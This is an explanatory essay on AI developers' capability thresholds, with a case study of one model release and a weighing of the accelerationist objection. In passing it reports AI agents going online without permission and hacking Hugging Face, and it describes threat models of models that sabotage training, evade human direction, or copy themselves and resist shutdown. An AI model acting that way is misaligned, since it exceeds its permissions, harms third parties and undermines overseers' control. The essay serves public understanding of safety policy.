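# Do AI capability thresholds rest on evidence? The accelerationist objection and the record

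## What capability thresholds are and how developers act on them

A capability threshold is a described level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches it, or once the developer cannot rule out that it has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, have all published thresholds since 2023. Most concern how a model might help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Others concern the model's own conduct or its use to speed up AI research.

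### From threat model to safeguard

Developers publish their thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A current example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026 and is the ninth version since September 2023. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defines as harms large enough to threaten human survival or the stability of global systems.

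Each threshold is based on a threat model, a causal path from an AI model's ability to a severe harm that specifies who acts, with what help, and against what obstacles. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes one such path, in which individuals or small groups with limited resources use an AI model's help to make a chemical or biological weapon. Their obstacle is a lack of skill. The threshold is therefore whether the AI model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon.

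Developers then test whether the model has reached the threshold. Some tests are automated, with fixed questions or tasks that software can score. In others, known as red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Company staff weigh the results and decide whether the model has reached the threshold. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions based on these risk assessments. The company concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which test results would settle the matter, so staff rely a good deal on judgement.

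A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse or theft of a model. It may be a classifier (an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers), a limit on who gets access, or protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Filters and access limits work only while the developer keeps the weights private. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and remove the developer's safeguards.

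### The if-then form

Anthropic describes its original 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments: if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place. For example, if a model could help create dangerous weapons, Anthropic would bring in stricter measures against misuse and theft of the weights. A company that does not have Y ready therefore may not release a model that can do X.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, loosened this. Anthropic now keeps two lists of measures for each threshold. It plans to take the measures on the first list whatever its competitors do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry but will not promise to follow it alone. Its stated reason is that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy has mostly dropped the numbered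 AI Safety Levels, but still uses "ASL-3" as the name of a package of protections.

A threshold describes an ability rather than an event because developers can examine abilities before release, but attacks can be recorded only afterwards. A model can therefore cross a threshold without anyone having been harmed or having tried to do harm. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds do not mention past incidents. The company's threshold for AI research is a partial exception, since one way of meeting it depends on the observed or expected pace of progress.

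The table gives the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy, with its key phrases in quotation marks.

| Domain | Ability that meets the threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections: classifiers, vetted exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find flaws, threat intelligence, security controls |
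| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses; advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Autonomy: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the model, which has wide access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", so that sabotage is plausible | Report on the models' capabilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the level of risk |
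| AI research: automated R&D in key domains | The model can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects; log all critical AI development; test alignment; obtain outside review of its reports |
| Cyber operations | No threshold in the policy | Cyber tests and safeguards exist outside the threshold scheme |

An autonomy threshold generally covers models that can pursue goals, spread or evade human direction without help. "Misaligned" means that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic's version of the threshold depends as much on where people use the model as on what it can do. The company thinks the most likely place is inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

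An AI research threshold applies to models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic will consider its own threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the rate of progress doubles and this is plausibly due in large part to automation. The policy illustrates the doubling with a developer that, in a normal year, uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for an "effective" scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81. Twice the output per researcher would not count by itself, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its speed.

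The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons on May 26, 2026, saying it wanted to track the threat of concern more closely. In February, the company had described that threat as damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current text covers weapons with consequences comparable to the pandemic's or worse, and specifies the scarce expertise a model would have to replace.

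OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels, High and Critical, in each of three domains: biology and chemistry, cyber operations, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, High meant meaningfully helping a novice create a known threat, and Critical included enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cyber operations, High covered automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A model at High needed safeguards before release, while one at Critical needed them during development too. The framework listed autonomy as a subject for research but set no threshold for it. OpenAI has since announced that it will rewrite the framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, set "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations,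 harmful manipulation and AI research, and dealt separately with models that might undermine human control.

### One decision: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators tested the model before release, including Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided. Anthropic ran its own threshold tests without the product's filters because it wanted to measure what the model itself could do.

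The evidence on weapons came from automated tests and expert red-teaming. Anthropic (2026) reserves the more expensive work with human experts and participants for frontier models, and it ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released soon afterwards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covered virology tasks, questions on bioweapons, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials of whether the model's help improves people's plans for acquiring a weapon. A more recent automated test, aimed at novel weapons, has the model predict the properties of RNA sequences and then design new ones.

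In a brief judgement on CB-1, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, because it was broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" that way. Anthropic did not establish that the model has this ability. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, the company wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1.

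Anthropic reached the opposite result on CB-2 and gave more reasons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 again compares the model with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below the threshold. The two models differed only modestly across the tests. Expert red-teamers found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on the weaknesses that had kept its predecessor below CB-2. Opus 5.5 produced few new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that non-experts in the area did not notice. CB-2 requires a model to replace a specialist, and a team using Opus 5.5 would still need one to catch such errors.

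That reasoning relies more on people's assessments than on test scores. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for the earlier Mythos 5.1 decision, observed that most of Anthropic's case depended on the model's failures in red-teaming: poor strategic judgement, a lack of expert-level ideas, and badly calibrated technical guidance. The Opus 5.5 decision builds on the Mythos one, so it depends on those findings too. By contrast, Anthropic can cite a test score for the AI research threshold. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved, below the 85% that the company would expect of a model able to replace its researchers.

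Because Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, it released it with ASL-3 protections, including real-time classifiers. It also went beyond what CB-1 required by adding the expanded biology safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which restrict "dual-use" research, meaning work that could serve harm as well as good. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it also treats as having reached CB-1, without these additional safeguards. So the company tightens its safeguards to some extent as a model approaches CB-2, before it judges that the model has reached that threshold.

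These filters also block some legitimate work, and Anthropic has adjusted them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology. Organisations can apply for verified access if the safeguards on Opus 5.5 interfere with their biological research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Opus 5.5 also sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, although the policy has no cyber threshold that would trigger this.

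### Terms for risk and harm

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet. Suppose twenty students each try to write a working laboratory protocol. Three of the ten who have only the internet succeed, compared with six of the ten who also have a model. The uplift is thirty percentage points.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines and textbooks, already allow. A model that recites a dangerous recipe found in any university textbook adds almost no marginal risk, though the recipe is still dangerous. Anthropic's policy uses "marginal" risk differently, to mean the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' AI systems. A decision to go ahead that relies heavily on this comparison needs the approval of Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit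 Trust, a separate oversight body. Marginal risk in either sense depends on the choice of baseline. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023, so that a model's help still counts even if other recent models already give it.

Observed harm is damage to people, systems or property that has happened and that investigators can trace in part to a model. If an intruder uses a model to write the code that shuts down a hospital's computers, that is observed harm. A high score on a virology test is not observed harm, and neither is a pathogen request that a filter blocked.

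Precautionary activation means switching on a threshold's safeguards because the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it could not rule out the relevant uplift in biology. Such a precaution differs from a false alarm, which is a warning or safeguard for a danger that was not present. A town that boards up its windows for a hurricane that then turns out to sea has taken a precaution rather than had a false alarm, because there was a hurricane.

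Accelerationists and effective altruists are both prominent in the dispute over whether thresholds are well founded. Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI faster and that most restraint on it does more harm than good. They include the online movement "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, and much of the technology right, the investors and founders aligned with conservative politics in the United States. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that directs money and careers to wherever it estimates they will do the most good, and its donors have become large funders of research on catastrophic AI risk. Many accelerationists call people who take such risks seriously "doomers", whether or not they have any tie to EA.

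## The accelerationist case against the thresholds

The accelerationist objection slightly predates the thresholds. In June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its first policy, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote the objection's best-known statement, a16z's *Why AI Will Save the World*. He was answering people who feared that AI would kill everyone. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, directed the objection at Anthropic by name. In September 2026 President Donald Trump, the Pentagon and several allied groups took up parts of it.

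Most of these texts are polemics about AI risk in general, so a reader has to assemble the case against capability thresholds from them. At its strongest it has four premises:

1. The thresholds come from a small community whose members already believed that AI might cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody has observed the harms that the thresholds name.
3. Tests of what a model knows do not show that anyone could use it to cause those harms.
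4. Safeguards cost users and science something now.

The conclusion is that the thresholds should not govern what companies release.

Evidence could in principle confirm or refute each of the first three premises. The fourth is partly factual, since one can count blocked requests and delayed projects. It also contains most of the argument's value judgments, because the conclusion follows only if a burden that people bear now should outweigh a harm that nobody has yet seen.

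### The premises in their holders' words

Sacks argued for the first premise in a November 2025 post on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", claiming that a network of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money, more than $1 billion by her count, to a few donors. As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. This is weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many ways other than philanthropic funding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry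 about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the donors talk about.

Andreessen (2023) distrusts experts more broadly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that the people closest to the buyer have the useful knowledge and that no central body can gather it. He attacks credentialed experts who deal in abstract theories and never bear the consequences, "playing God with everyone else's lives". He does not discuss thresholds, but they fit this description fairly well. A few specialists at one company decide how much virology millions of users may ask about, and a biologist whose question the filter blocks had no part in the decision.

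Adelstein also objected that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people take it seriously. He is right that the origin of a belief does not make it false. But the first premise can still matter because developers rely partly on judgement to reach their decisions. Anthropic's staff used a good deal of it when they treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. When people use judgement to fill a gap left by the tests, their prior beliefs affect the result, and the effect is larger when the tests are worse.

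In 2023, Andreessen challenged the second premise by asking those who feared extinction, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how anyone could tell that a "danger zone" was near. He thought these questions went mostly unanswered, and he called the position non-scientific.

Sacks applied much the same test to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Sacks asked what Coxon had brought forward. According to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that takes Sacks's side, Coxon had produced no memo, no data and no incident that Anthropic had hidden. When WIRED asked him whether the company was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." The press had treated his forecast as a disclosure.

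That criticism of the coverage of Coxon is fair, but it leaves out some of the evidence available when he resigned. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents went online without permission and did things nobody had approved. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* recounts one in which OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. So the second premise needs a separate check in each domain, because it could be true of biological weapons and false of cyber operations.

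Accelerationists have written least about the third premise, although it follows from Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis. A capability threshold partly answers his question about the danger zone, because it names an ability that the developer then tests for. An accelerationist can reply that the developer is testing the wrong thing. A written test can show that a model answers virology questions correctly, but someone who wants to start an epidemic also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and patience, which the test doesn't measure. Academic sceptics have made this argument more carefully than Andreessen or Sacks.

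The manifesto is most forceful about the harm of restraint. Andreessen believes "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He thinks AI could fix scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. His earlier essay for a16z had also promised far more new medicines. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. If that holds for AI, a company that withholds a useful model gives up a small part of its value, and the public loses the rest.

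Andreessen's historical example is nuclear power. He blames the Precautionary Principle for preventing the large-scale use of civilian reactors, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. The principle is roughly that people should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it, and precautionary activation follows a similar rule.

Good evidence supports a modest version of the fourth premise. Anthropic's decision to loosen Claude Fable 5's biology filters suggests that the filters had been blocking a good deal of harmless work. The claim about lives is harder to support. Nobody has observed the deaths that a faster model would have prevented. Andreessen gave no figure for them, and any figure would have been a forecast like Coxon's. An accelerationist who counts only what people have observed has to leave out most of these deaths too.

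The disagreement over values remains even if both sides accept forecasts. Suppose a safeguard slows medical research enough that 100 people die, but might avert a pandemic that would kill a million. It saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of the pandemic by more than one in ten thousand. Accelerationists object that nobody knows whether the true reduction is one in a thousand or one in ten million, so anyone with a frightening enough story can make the calculation favour restraint. Andreessen therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to slow AI development. Someone could accept all four premises and put the burden on the developer instead, and no test of a model would show who was right.

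Andreessen also argues that restraint won't work. Plutonium is hard to obtain, he writes, but AI is "math and code" and has already spread. If a model that anyone can download is as capable as the one behind Anthropic's filters, the filters still have their drawbacks but stop very little. How far this is true depends on the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones when the filters are in use, which Andreessen could not have known in 2023.

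### Three different objections

People who make this case often conflate three claims: that the threats are fiction, that they are possible but unproven, and that the warnings are a commercial strategy. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Trump made the first claim on September 14, 2026. In a post reproduced in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also compared the warnings to those about climate change. The newsletter From the New World had earlier dismissed *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The newsletter's writer thought the forecast owed more to "severe mental illness than empirical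 reality".

To show that a threat is fiction, one has to find a step in the threat model that cannot happen, perhaps one that depends on a laboratory skill that no written or spoken advice can replace. One clear demonstration that the step can happen would then refute the claim. Trump and the newsletter's writer, however, were dismissing human extinction and robot armies, not the kind of threat model developers use. CB-1, by contrast, concerns a novice who gets help from a chatbot, and someone who finds robot armies absurd could still find that plausible.

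Andreessen comes close to that position. Andreessen (2023) rejected the idea of software that springs to life and decides to murder people, and described AI as a technology that people own and control. But in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), he accepted one risk: "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things." He included terrorists and hostile governments, and added "no question". So the accelerationists' best-known text gives little support to the view that misuse is fiction, since Andreessen objected to restriction as a response to misuse that he thought was real.

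The second claim, that the threats are unproven, is more cautious and harder to dismiss. Sacks makes it in his criticism of Coxon, and some people who are not accelerationists partly agree. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for the companies than talk of hacking incidents, surveillance or warfare (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). But she wants more attention to the dangers that exist today, which is not what Sacks is arguing for.

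Researchers and investigators could settle this claim by measuring uplift and looking for misuse in real cases. Until they do, "unproven" describes the evidence and does not mean that the model is safe. Anyone who holds this view should say beforehand how large an effect would change their mind, and should change it if a good study finds an effect that large.

Sacks made the commercial claim on October 14, 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his charge that the company was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that an industry or a firm shapes the rules to its own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. The mechanism is plausible, because a law that requires expensive testing is a small burden for a company with billions in revenue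 but may put a firm of ten people out of business.

The evidence about motives, which bears on this claim, is mixed. The Associated Press report found that Anthropic and OpenAI had much to gain from appearing careful, since both needed new capital before listing their shares. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder, "aren't faking it", though he relied on his own experience of corporate spin. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve.

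The blogger Zvi points out in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their current employees from talking about extinction risk, which they would probably not do if fear were good for sales. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that AI companies use fear to sell their products, but a company could still want its executives to give the warnings and everyone else to keep quiet. The discouragement is also incomplete, since Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly endorsed Coxon's warning within an hour and a half.

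The capture argument is much stronger against Anthropic's lobbying than against its decision to restrict Opus 5.5, unless the company expects voluntary safeguards to become compulsory for everyone. A law binds competitors, so a rich company may profit from it, while a filter that Anthropic puts on its own model mainly inconveniences its customers, who can take their work elsewhere.

Even proof of a commercial motive would not settle whether the danger is real. Anthropic's warnings could be good for its business and also correct, or they could be sincere and wrong. Andreessen allowed for a mix of motives when he divided advocates of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms economists take from American Prohibition. The Baptists believed that alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers made money from the ban.

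Trump's post of September 14 mixes up the claims. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which casts suspicion on the companies' motives. But Sacks's theory requires the regulation to help Anthropic, while Trump assumed that it would ruin the industry. If Trump was right about its effects, the companies were arguing against their own interests, which is usually a reason to take someone more seriously.

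### The criticism after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's thread had 173 million views by September 25. In the days after he posted it, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all endorsed some way of pacing the development of frontier AI. The administration responded quickly. Besides the "hoax" posts, Trump wrote that those who warned about AI were working for people without the country's best interests in mind (Hindustan Times, *‘Will be bigger than internet’*). A Pentagon account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". On September 16, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). The next day, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

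Jensen Huang's criticism has been more restrained. He runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, and Texas Public Radio counts him among the leading opponents of a slowdown and advocates of light regulation. People can agree with him without believing in a hoax. But he has an obvious commercial interest in more AI, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial interest should discount his reassurances too.

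Other critics targeted the people who test the models. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared them with the disinformation experts whom the group blames for online censorship. It singled out METR, one of the outside evaluators of Opus 5.5, because METR's chief executive had argued for open borders and because METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets over half its money from the federal government. This argument repeats the first premise but points to politics instead of philanthropy. It gives readers some reason to check METR's work, but the complaint about open borders has no bearing on whether METR measured a model's abilities correctly.

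Sacks was more interested in how Coxon's message had spread. *Follow the Power* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that three people from AI policy organisations shared his thread within 15 minutes. Some of those organisations had received money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The newsletter's writer admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The timing suggests that someone briefed the newspaper and that advocates were ready to help, as they usually are when a campaigner has news. It is little help in judging whether Coxon's forecast is sound.

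Tyler Johnston (2026) examined the other side's publicity in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*. With the help of AI tools, he ran keyword searches on X and collected over 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that had promoted the criticism. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time and became much more common just after the resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, published four days after Coxon's thread, probably explains the attention to METR.

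He found that much of the activity came from overlapping groups of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. Among them were Andreessen's firm and Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates favourable to AI. According to Texas Public Radio, the fund's founders were Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's role counts against the view that the big AI companies are simply promoting fear, since the fund campaigns against regulation.

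Johnston is a participant in this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. His earlier investigation with the journalist Taylor Lorenz, *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, was also about pro-AI political groups. It linked Leading the Future to several accounts that mocked its opponents under false identities.

His method has limits too. Because he looked for accounts that promoted the criticism, his collection cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. A keyword search misses posts that make the same point in other words, and it can pick up posts that mention a term for unrelated reasons. The sudden rise after September 8 fits a coordinated campaign, but it would also appear if many people who already disliked effective altruism had read the same news on the same evening.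 Johnston acknowledges that some busy critics had no known connection to the industry, including a few on the left who regard the safety warnings as industry hype.

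## Why developers act before harm is observed

Developers mostly concede that nobody has yet observed the catastrophes their thresholds describe, but argue that waiting for one would be a mistake. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold in biology and did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. It also admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not predict real misuse with any certainty.

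The companies' documents contain four arguments for acting on evidence this incomplete: some harms cannot be undone, safeguards take months to build, nobody can recall a copied model, and harm may be discovered late. Each argument supports different safeguards and applies better to some domains than others.

### Harm that cannot be undone

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a new pathogen combining high mortality with easy transmission could kill millions, and that society has few defences against one. A contagious disease keeps spreading even after whoever released it is caught. The argument is weaker for chemical weapons, because a gas does not reproduce. OpenAI considers chemical weapons potentially less severe and prioritises its biology tests.

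Cyber harm is partly reversible. OpenAI's researchers used a restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A patch protects everyone who installs it, but it can't recover stolen files or undo a death caused by a hospital computer outage.

Anthropic's autonomy threshold concerns sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raised those odds by half, its expected harm would be about half the expected harm of the catastrophe. Nobody could observe a rise from 2% to 3%, for instance, even after it had happened. Faster AI research is easier to reverse, because a company can slow down again unless people have lost control of the systems by then.

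Accelerationists can reply that delay also causes irreversible harm, because patients can die waiting for a delayed drug. That is true, but the loss depends on how long the delay lasts, and a developer that holds a model back can still release it next month. Nobody can end a pandemic by a similar decision once it has begun. This difference supports short delays and safeguards that a company can loosen later much more than it supports permanent restrictions.

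### Safeguards take time to build

If a safeguard takes six months to build, a developer that starts only when the dangerous ability arrives goes six months without protection. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's early preparedness work, told the US Senate that the company would forecast risks so that it could develop its defences ahead of time. Google DeepMind's framework sets an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level for a similar reason, so that the company has warning before its next round of tests.

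Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that one safeguard project took seven and a half months. On February 19, 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty. Anthropic finished the project on October 6, ahead of schedule.

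Developers can have much less warning than that. In August 2026, after a few days of tests on its unreleased Astra model, OpenAI concluded overnight that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, 25 days later, the company had confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release in *Path to Astra*. This suggests that some safeguards take weeks rather than months, although OpenAI could build on those it already had for models rated High.

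In biology, the safeguards also have to work very well. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the company needed "near perfection", with people ready to quickly catch anything the automated filters missed.

Safeguards take time to build, which is a stronger reason to build them early than to switch them on early. A company could run a finished filter silently, recording what it would have blocked, until the evidence improved. OpenAI switched on early versions of its biology safeguards for o3, a model it still placed below High, and used what it learned to improve the filters and its human review. It could have learned some of this from a silent filter, but not how users behave when the filter blocks them.

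This argument applies in every domain, but it is strongest for security against well-funded attackers and for AI research, where OpenAI's High threshold is largely a reminder to invest before models reach Critical. It is weakest for limits on access, because a company can impose them in a day.

### Copied weights cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights, or loses them to a thief, cannot get every copy back. OpenAI therefore treats releasing weights as a change that may require a new assessment, and says its testers should then retrain the model as an attacker might.

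Most of the products that thresholds govern are different, because the model runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can later add a filter or withdraw the model, and the only thing it cannot take back is an answer that a user has already saved. The argument therefore supports protecting the weights much more than it supports filtering customers' questions. OpenAI's thresholds partly follow this logic, since a model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs stronger security but no new filters against misuse.

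Theft of model weights matters most in biology, cyber operations and AI research, where a thief could use the model's abilities directly. It matters less for the kind of sabotage Anthropic describes, in which the model does its damage inside the company that owns it. If another developer publishes equally capable weights, guarding one's own has only delayed others' access to those abilities.

### Harm may come to light late

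*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is good evidence for precaution in at least one domain. OpenAI had used its estimate of the model's ability to decide whether to monitor it, so the error also left OpenAI without the monitoring that might have revealed it. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes.

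Sabotage is the clearest case for this argument, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have gone unnoticed. Doctors might at first mistake a deliberate disease outbreak for a natural one, and even investigators who knew it was deliberate would need the attacker's records to learn whether a model had helped. A victim of cyber espionage may never discover it, unlike a victim of extortion, who finds out at once. A company can see how fast its own research is going, but outsiders may not learn of a sudden acceleration until months later.

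The argument is easy to abuse, because someone could cite any discovered harm as proof that thresholds are needed and still insist, when none is found, that the harm is hidden. To avoid this, a developer has to say what traces a hidden harm would leave and look for them. It also has to accept that late discovery is mainly a reason to keep records and monitor use, which burdens legitimate biologists much less than refusing their requests does.

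### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

All four arguments apply only to risks that a developer takes seriously. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI says were partly inspired by Meta's framework. The criteria date from April 2025. OpenAI still used its own framework to rate Astra in September 2026, although it had already decided to rewrite that framework.

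| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm | How likely anyone is to follow that path |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Whether a high score means practical ability |
| Severe | The threat model would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | How probable a loss of that size is |
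| Net new | Nobody could cause this harm at the same scale or cost, or with the same skills, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) without frontier AI | How much today's other AI models already add |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it begins | Whether earlier warning signs would give people time to act |

OpenAI judged that biology and chemistry, cyber operations, and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. It made nuclear weapons a subject for research instead, partly because it cannot study them fully without classified information. It did the same with autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and resists shutdown, because the threat models for it were not mature enough.

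OpenAI also removed persuasion, which the first version of the framework had tracked. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and kept investigating influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi replied that a need for wider solutions "does not get OpenAI off the hook", and that persuasion should at least have remained a research subject. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, and OpenAI has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that code.

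OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks shows that it does not choose those risks by how much harm people have observed. It had already caught people using its products for influence operations when it dropped persuasion, and it kept biology without citing any attack. Accelerationists could call that backwards. The best defence is that a company can watch influence operations and correct its response as it goes, so a threshold set in advance is less necessary.

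OpenAI's "plausible" criterion probably does not answer the charge of speculation. It requires only that someone can identify a causal path, and one can be invented for almost anything. The criterion is enough to rebut the claim that a threat is impossible, but it mostly restates the point in dispute when the objection is that the threat is unproven.

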